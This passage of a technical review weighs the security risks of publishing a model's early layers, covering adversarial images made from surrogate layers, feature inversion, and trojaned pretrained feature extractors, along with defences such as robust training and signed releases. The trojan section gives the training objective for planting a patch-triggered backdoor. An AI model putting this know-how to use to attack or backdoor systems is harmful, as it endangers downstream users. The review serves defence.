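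Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022) come closest to measuring what a developer can achieve with frozen public layers in *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, froze the first few layers, and retrained everything above them adversarially from scratch. Layer counts in the table include convolutional layers but not shortcuts.

| Network | Layers frozen | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Accuracy under attack if the frozen layers were robust (%) |
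|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | None of 17 | 84.01 | 48.38 | 48.38 |
| ResNet | First 5 | 83.02 | 43.10 | 47.53 |
| ResNet | First 9 | 72.48 | 17.45 | 47.25 |
| VGG | None of 13 | 79.91 | 42.46 | 42.46 |
| VGG | First 2 | 78.16 | 33.45 | 42.77 |
| VGG | First 3 | 63.96 | 22.65 | 42.60 |

Adversarial training failed when 11 ordinarily trained layers were frozen in the ResNet, or four in the VGG, leaving accuracy no better than chance. The private layers could still learn when the frozen layers below them had been trained adversarially (last column), so freezing alone doesn't explain the failure.

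These results are encouraging for a developer who freezes only a few early layers. In the ResNet, retraining the other layers recovered nearly all of the robustness, whereas a network without adversarial training had 0% accuracy under attack. The attacks used the weights of the finished model, so the protection doesn't depend on keeping the defence or the private layers secret. However, the networks are small, and their frozen layers had been trained on the same task, which would not usually be true of public layers.

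### When a robust encoder gives a robust model

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, worked out how far an encoder's robustness carries over when the private part is a single linear layer. Let s_y be the score of the class the model chooses, s_j the score of another class, and w_y and w_j their weights. The chosen label can't change if every perturbation within the budget satisfies

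‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖ ≤ the smallest value, over the other classes j, of (s_y − s_j) / ‖w_y − w_j‖

If the closest competing class scores 3 points lower and the difference between the two classes' weight vectors has length 1.5, the features can move by up to 2 without changing the label. A larger move may change it. A second theorem bounds how much an attack can raise the average loss. The bound grows with the size of the last layer's weights and with the average distance an attacker can move the features, which Nern and colleagues call the adversarial sensitivity score.

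The guarantee is conservative. On a CIFAR-10 classifier built on a robust CIFAR-100 encoder, 42.2% of images were classified correctly under attack, but only 13.4% met its condition. The guarantee could also fail if the search missed the worst perturbation, because a stronger attack might move the features further.

A developer can compute the sensitivity score on unlabelled images before building anything. The table compares this score with the results for adversarially trained encoders. Scores are comparable only between tasks that use the same encoder.

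| Encoder and new task | Sensitivity score | New last layer only: clean / attacked accuracy (%) | Ordinary full fine-tuning: clean / attacked accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9 / 42.2 | 94.2 / 3.9 |
| ImageNet to landscapes and buildings | 2.75 | 91.2 / 85.3 | 93.9 / 85.8 |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92 / 16 | 98.6 / 38.4 |
| ImageNet to clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 53.2 | 87 / 0 | 95.7 / 63.5 |

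On the encoder's own ImageNet images, the score was 1.27. Robustness carried over well to the landscape photographs, which look fairly similar to ImageNet images, but not to the small images of clothing, which had to be enlarged to fit the encoder. Ordinary fine-tuning nearly wiped out the CIFAR-100 encoder's robustness on CIFAR-10, but improved the ImageNet encoder's weakest results. The score doesn't predict what happens after full fine-tuning, so a developer has to test the fine-tuned model separately.

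The theorems don't directly cover a release of early layers, because g would contain many nonlinear layers. A developer could treat everything below the last layer as the encoder, but that encoder would include private layers, so the developer would have to measure how far an attack moves the features after those layers, not just after h.

### If the public layers have to stay fixed

Some developers lack the resources to retrain the public layers, or can't change them because they run on users' devices. Adversarially training only a new last layer is unlikely to help them. When Zhou and colleagues tried this for traffic signs, the L4A and AdvEncoder attacks still changed the label of more than half the images on average, and accuracy on clean images fell. A developer who can choose the split point should freeze as few layers as the task allows and train the rest adversarially.

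Cleaning up the input doesn't work well either. Zhou and colleagues tried 19 ways of altering images, including blurring, compression and noise. Even at the highest strength, every method except Gaussian blur left the L4A attack with a success rate above 55%. Artificial fog and snow cut accuracy on unattacked images by more than 50% at the mildest setting.

Input dropout did better against forced labels. When Wang and colleagues deleted about 40% of the pixels in face images, the rate of forced labels fell to 30.3% and accuracy to 91.4%. On the iris model, however, deleting just 2% of the pixels lowered accuracy to 51.93%. They also note that an attacker can get around this defence by including dropout when making the image.

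The pruned checkers are an option because they are made by removing weights from the frozen layers, without retraining them. Pruning a single model is much less useful. Zhou and colleagues had to remove at least 60% of an encoder's weights before attacks became even slightly less effective, and by then accuracy had fallen by nearly 30%. The checkers probably work better because several differently pruned models have to agree, although the results may also differ because Wu and colleagues tested a different attack, based on feature matching.

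Wang and colleagues also suggest building models on several public networks and combining their predictions by vote, but they did not measure how well this works. An attacker who knows the networks could try to match features in all of them at once, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that fooled a group of models in a similar way.

Two measures that need fewer resources apply to the private layers. Developers can use the limit on feature values that nearly stopped Rezaei and Liu's attack, and they can penalise large weights in the last layer. Nern and colleagues found that the penalty reduced the extra loss under attack from 0.74 to 0.46 on CIFAR-10 with the CIFAR-100 encoder, and from 9.4 to 7.3 on clothing with the ImageNet encoder. The clothing model was still very fragile, so a developer with several public encoders to choose from may gain more by comparing their robustness on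 the new task.

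## Choices for those who release models

A developer deciding whether to publish early layers needs to know how much they would add to what attackers can already do. Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2023), in *Balancing Transparency and Risk*, reviewed the main attacks on open models and noted that all of them also work to some extent without full access, but are harder to carry out. The added difficulty depends partly on whether the attacker can make or download similar layers.

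### Making similar layers from a few images

*Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who has no access to the target model's weights, training data or outputs. The attacker has only 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per category, and trains a small ResNet-18 on them. This network classified only 2.36% of new images correctly, compared with 63.24% for a surrogate trained on the full 1.2 million images.

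Its first layer was still good enough for an attack. Sun and colleagues changed each image until its first-layer features resembled those of an image from another class, then counted how often the target model still labeled the changed images correctly.

The attacker's weights differ from the target's, so the attack has to tolerate errors in them. Suppose the attacker has the original four-pixel filter, (1, −1, 1, −1), and the target has the fine-tuned version, (0.9, −1, 1, −0.9), which outputs 0.09 on the clean image. The attacker's filter outputs the same 0.09 if the first and last pixels are 10% darker. An error in the first layer's weights can therefore be treated as a small change to the image. Sun and colleagues look for an altered image x′ that still works under the worst such changes, Δ and Δ′:

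minimise over x′: the maximum over Δ and Δ′ of d(h̃(x′ + Δ), h̃(t + Δ′))

Here h̃ is the first layer the attacker built, t is the image to imitate, and d is the distance between features. The table shows the average accuracy of seven ImageNet classifiers under these attacks. All the attacks use the same standard gradient method.

| What the attacker uses | Images used to train it | Target accuracy, budget 0.1 (%) | Target accuracy, budget 0.05 (%) |
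|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 66.99 | 66.99 |
| Whole surrogate | 1,000 | 50.31 | 58.80 |
| First layer of the surrogate | 1,000 | 26.69 | 47.58 |
| First layer, allowing for weight errors | 1,000 | 17.37 | 42.61 |
| Whole surrogate | 1.2 million | 14.25 | 23.69 |

Sun and colleagues report that their attack comes within about 3% of attacks that use the full training data. That is true at a budget of 0.1, which lets each pixel change by about 25 of the 255 brightness steps, but the gap is about 19 points at 0.05, the budget Ban and Dong used for L4A. Even at 0.1, the strongest attack that used the full training data lowered accuracy to 9.74%.

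An attacker may not need to train anything. A ResNet-50 already trained on STL-10, a different set of photographs, lowered the targets' average accuracy to 15.96% at the larger budget. Using more than the first block of the home-made network did not improve the attack, and using its final layer made the attack much worse. An attacker can therefore easily replace the first layers of an ordinary image network, but not the later ones.

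Sun and colleagues' main experiments don't test their attack with the target's own first layer, which would be the most useful comparison for a releaser. L4A does use the exact first layer, and on ImageNet it caused only 37% error, compared with about 57% for Sun and colleagues' attack at the same budget. This doesn't settle whether having the exact layer helps an attacker, because the two attacks are hard to compare. L4A uses one perturbation for every image, while Sun and colleagues make a new one for each.

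### Do these results apply to large current models?

All the targets in these tests were older convolutional networks, but many current encoders are transformers trained on far more data. According to the ultrasound benchmark *UltraBench 2* (2026), the largest version of DINOv3 has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.689 billion images. Even with that much data, its first layer may be easy to imitate, since networks trained on very different datasets learn similar edge filters.

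Tests on DINO, an earlier encoder of the same family, are more informative. L4A did little damage to fully fine-tuned DINO models even when it used the exact weights, and a first layer trained by the attacker would probably do no better. Attacks worked best on the seventh to ninth blocks, and a thousand photographs are unlikely to be enough to imitate layers that deep. For an encoder like this, publishing one block probably adds little risk, while publishing nine would give attackers layers they could not easily make themselves.

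MAE is different because its exact first block was enough to cause about 95% error. It is unknown whether a block the attacker built would work as well. If it would, withholding the original would provide very little protection.

Attackers can also download a large encoder instead of training a small one. If a private model started from a public encoder, its early layers are already roughly known, so publishing them reveals little unless fine-tuning changed them substantially.

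Layers that an attacker trains are much less useful for recovering people's text from stolen features than for causing wrong answers. Separately trained language models generally represent the same word with unrelated vectors, so the attacker needs the layers that produced the features, or many examples of those layers' output. Withholding early layers therefore probably protects stored features better than it prevents wrong answers.

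### Three levels of access

The table compares a service that people can only query, the same service after its early layers become public, and a model whose weights are all public. In the second case, the service uses the published layers unchanged.

| Attacker's aim | Query access only | Early layers also public | Whole model public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause any wrong answer | Possible with many queries, or with none through a surrogate | Easier on some networks: L4A caused 72% average error on a ResNet101 but 23% on fine-tuned DINO models | Very easy: accuracy fell to almost zero in tests by Sun and colleagues |
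| Force a chosen answer | Possible, but usually takes many queries | Depends on depth and task: at layer ten, about 1% success on faces and 44% on traffic signs | Easy without a defence, because the attacker has the full gradient |
| Copy the private layers | Possible by training on the answers; harder for larger models | Almost no help with six layers of Llama 2 70B; some help with small image networks | Nothing left to copy |
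| Check whether a record was in the training data | Possible if the service returns probabilities | Little extra help in small image networks; unclear for language models | Easier, because the attacker can compute the loss |
| Recover a user's input from stolen features | Possible if the attacker can also get features for their own text | Much easier, because the attacker can check each guess | Also possible from the deepest features: Słowikowski and Majewski recovered 73.0% of prompts exactly from the last layer |
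| Distribute a copy with a backdoor | No file to alter | Possible in principle | Possible |

Models can still be attacked when the public has only query access. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to attacks and defences from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) warn that determined attackers with enough resources can get around query limits and systems that detect suspicious queries. If a developer withholds early layers solely to prevent adversarial images, attackers may instead train a surrogate model to create them.

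NIST's guide describes a gray-box attacker who knows how a system represents its inputs as features. Someone with a model's published early layers is in a similar position. The guide is voluntary and does not recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the application.

### Choosing the layers

Developers should usually publish as few layers as the intended use allows. The first layers are the easiest to imitate, so publishing them adds the least to what attackers already have. Publishing fewer layers also makes forced answers and copying harder, but leaves downstream developers with more layers to train.

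A shallow split does not protect users who send features to a server, because early features are easy to invert. *Towards Confidential and Efficient LLM Inference with Dual Privacy Protection* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which only the embedding layer of a language model runs on the user's machine. To hide the text, the system runs that layer in a secure enclave and replaces sensitive tokens with similar ones, rather than relying on the split. A developer who expects users to send features from public layers needs a separate protection, such as encryption.

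#### Layers that private task data has not changed

A developer who has fine-tuned a model on private data can publish the early layers from before the fine-tuning. This follows Gecko's rule that the public part should reveal nothing extra about the private part's answers. It keeps the private task data out of the published weights and makes the private layers harder to copy. The published layers will be less suited to the private task, but this matters only if the service has to use those same layers.

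This does not protect people whose data was in the pretraining set. Hintersdorf and colleagues point out that deleting private information from a website does not remove it from a model that has already learned from it. A developer who knows that the pretraining data is sensitive can remove those records before training, or train with differential privacy, which loses some accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues recommend also testing how much a model trained with differential privacy leaks, because the theoretical guarantee is often a poor guide to the privacy achieved in practice. They add that differential privacy protects the data but not the model, so it would not stop anyone from copying the private layers.

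#### Different layers in the deployed model

The service can also run early layers that differ from the published ones. Ordinary fine-tuning takes the least work, but it gave little protection against DTA. Retraining the layers to move their features away from the published ones protects better against attacks that force a particular answer than against attacks that cause any error.

Training a separate network for release would change the early layers much more. An attacker would then have to rely on attacks that transfer between networks with no shared weights. In Sun and colleagues' tests, attacks from a separately trained surrogate still lowered accuracy from 66.99% to 23.69% at the smaller budget. That surrogate was a complete network trained on the same task, so an attacker with only a few layers of a different network should do worse.

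Training a second network for release adds costs, though a small one may be enough. DINOv3's developers trained smaller versions to imitate the 7-billion-parameter original, and a developer could publish the early layers of such a version while keeping the original private. However, a separate network doesn't work if users are meant to run the first part of the service on their own machines, because the private layers can only use features from the network they were trained with.

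### Robust training and attack tests

Training the layers to resist attacks before release helps most when downstream developers keep them frozen. In tests by Bakiskan and colleagues, freezing robust layers barely reduced accuracy under attack. Robust layers help much less when a developer fine-tunes the whole model without further adversarial training.

Large systems often keep their encoders frozen. According to *Dithering Defense* (2026), the vision-language model PaliGemma does this with its encoder, SigLIP, and making that encoder robust afterwards would mean retraining the entire model. If the encoder's developer makes it robust during pretraining, everyone who builds on it can benefit. But this would make pretraining much more expensive and probably reduce accuracy on ordinary images for every user, including those who face no attackers.

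A robust model can also look safer than it is. Sun and colleagues attacked two adversarially trained ResNet-50s, allowing changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, far larger than those used in training. The table shows the models' accuracy.

| Budget in training | No attack (%) | Attack from a surrogate trained on all the data (%) | Attack from the home-made first layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 55.62 | 48.11 | 29.13 |
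| 8/255 | 41.68 | 38.24 | 26.14 |

On these models, the home-made first layer caused far more errors than the fully trained surrogate. Sun and colleagues leave the reason to future work. A releaser who tested only with an ordinary surrogate would have greatly overstated the model's robustness.

The model card should report the results of attacks that use only the published layers, at several depths. For each attack, it should give the perturbation budget, the error on clean images, the error under random noise of the same size, and whether the test model was frozen or fine-tuned. Without the first three figures, users can't easily tell how much damage the attack itself did. A developer who withholds the later layers can also test these attacks on the complete private model, which outsiders can do only by querying the service.

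General robustness results are not a substitute for testing an encoder against attacks that use its weights. *DINOv3* (2025), for example, cites established benchmarks of corrupted images and of natural photographs that models often get wrong. High scores on these benchmarks suggest that an encoder copes with bad weather or a poor camera, but the benchmarks don't include images designed using the encoder's weights.

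Attack tests also go out of date. Vassilev and colleagues explain that most defences have experimental support but no proof of security, so a new attack may defeat them. A model card should give the date of each test and name the attacks used. Attackers learn little from the published results, because they have the same layers and can run the same tests.

### Altered copies

Someone can also download a public extractor, add a backdoor and upload it again. Ji, Liu and colleagues showed experimentally in *Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor* (2019) that such a backdoor, or trojan, can survive when a victim builds a new model on the altered layers.

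Their attacker retrains the extractor together with a second network that turns any target image into a small patch. With the patch pasted onto another picture, the extractor should produce features that lead to the target image's label. The training minimises

(1 − α) · L(g(h_b(x)), y) + α · L(g(h_b(x_p)), y_t)

Here h_b is the altered extractor, x_p is the image x with the patch on it, and y_t is the label of the target image. The first term keeps the extractor accurate on normal images, and the second trains it to respond to the patch. Ji and colleagues started with α at 0.001, which weighted normal accuracy far more heavily. The attacker doesn't know what the victim will build, so the training uses ImageNet labels and the original network's upper layers as g.

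In one experiment, researchers added a backdoor triggered by an image patch to a VGG16 feature extractor, then trained a new classifier on it for five kinds of flower. Accuracy on normal images was 91.56%, compared with 91.70% for a classifier on the clean extractor, so the victim would notice nothing wrong. Adding the patch to an image produced the attacker's chosen label 38.15% of the time, compared with 3.14% on the clean model. When the victim fine-tuned the whole network, accuracy rose to as much as 95.24%, and the patch still worked 18.20% of the time. A high enough learning rate removed the backdoor but also lowered accuracy, and a victim who cannot see the attack's success rate would have no reason to accept that loss.

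The altered weights and features had almost the same overall distribution as the originals, so simple statistics did not reveal the backdoor, though a more specific test might. The backdoor was weaker in smaller networks. On the original ImageNet task, the patch worked 50.27% of the time on VGG16 and 31.04% on the smaller MobileNetV2. Ji and colleagues therefore suggest using smaller or compressed models.

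The attacker altered all of the convolutional layers, so the experiment does not show that a few early layers could hold the same backdoor. This should be harder in a convolutional network because, after two layers of 3-by-3 filters, each feature depends on only a 5-by-5 area of the image, and a patch in one corner cannot affect features elsewhere. Transformers do not have this limit, because attention can spread information from one patch to the whole image in the first block.

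A digital signature lets users check that they have the file the developer published. The developer computes a short code from the file's contents and signs it with a secret key, and users check the signature with a matching public key. If someone changes even one weight, the check fails. Signing takes almost no effort, so every release should include a signature.

A signature doesn't show that the layers are harmless. An attacker can sign an altered copy with their own key, so users have to know which key belongs to the real developer. The developer's training data may also have contained a backdoor. Hintersdorf and colleagues note that many open models come without their training data, which makes this hard to check. Anyone who compresses or fine-tunes the layers and shares the result has to sign the new file, because the original signature no longer matches.

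### Deciding whether to release

Abdelkader and colleagues hoped their results would discourage people from using public pretrained networks in sensitive applications "without adequate precautions". They tested models that add one new layer to a frozen public extractor, and the warning is reasonable for a face login or medical classifier built this way. It applies less directly to models built on a few early layers, where the main evidence of danger comes from L4A. Someone releasing early layers can pass on the warning by listing unsuitable uses in the model card.

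In a revised version of their review, Hintersdorf and colleagues argue that the benefits of openness outweigh the drawbacks for large language and image-generation models. Outsiders can look for flaws, researchers can test attacks and defences on current models, and developers can adapt a model with less data of their own, which puts fewer people's records at risk.

Releasing only the early layers preserves some of these benefits but not all. Developers can still adapt the layers, and researchers can still study them, but outsiders cannot examine how the complete model reaches its answers. People may also find it harder to prove that a company trained on their photographs without permission. Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest using membership inference to prove this, but in small image networks, most of the evidence is in the last layer, which stays private.

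Public early layers also make private inference more efficient, as in Gecko. *FuseFSS* (2026), which presents a faster way to run language models on private inputs, names healthcare and finance as fields that could benefit. It also warns that a provider who can't see users' requests will find it harder to notice abuse. It suggests checking who has access, limiting how often they send requests, and auditing answers where the system is meant to reveal them.

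A developer can't reverse a release, because taking the file down does not remove the copies that others have already made. *Taylor Unswift* (2024) points out that people who have a model's weights can use them for any purpose, including ones the developer has forbidden. If someone later discovers a stronger attack or finds private records in the training data, the developer can retrain the deployed model but can't fix the copies already downloaded. It is therefore safer to release a few layers first and publish more later if users need them.
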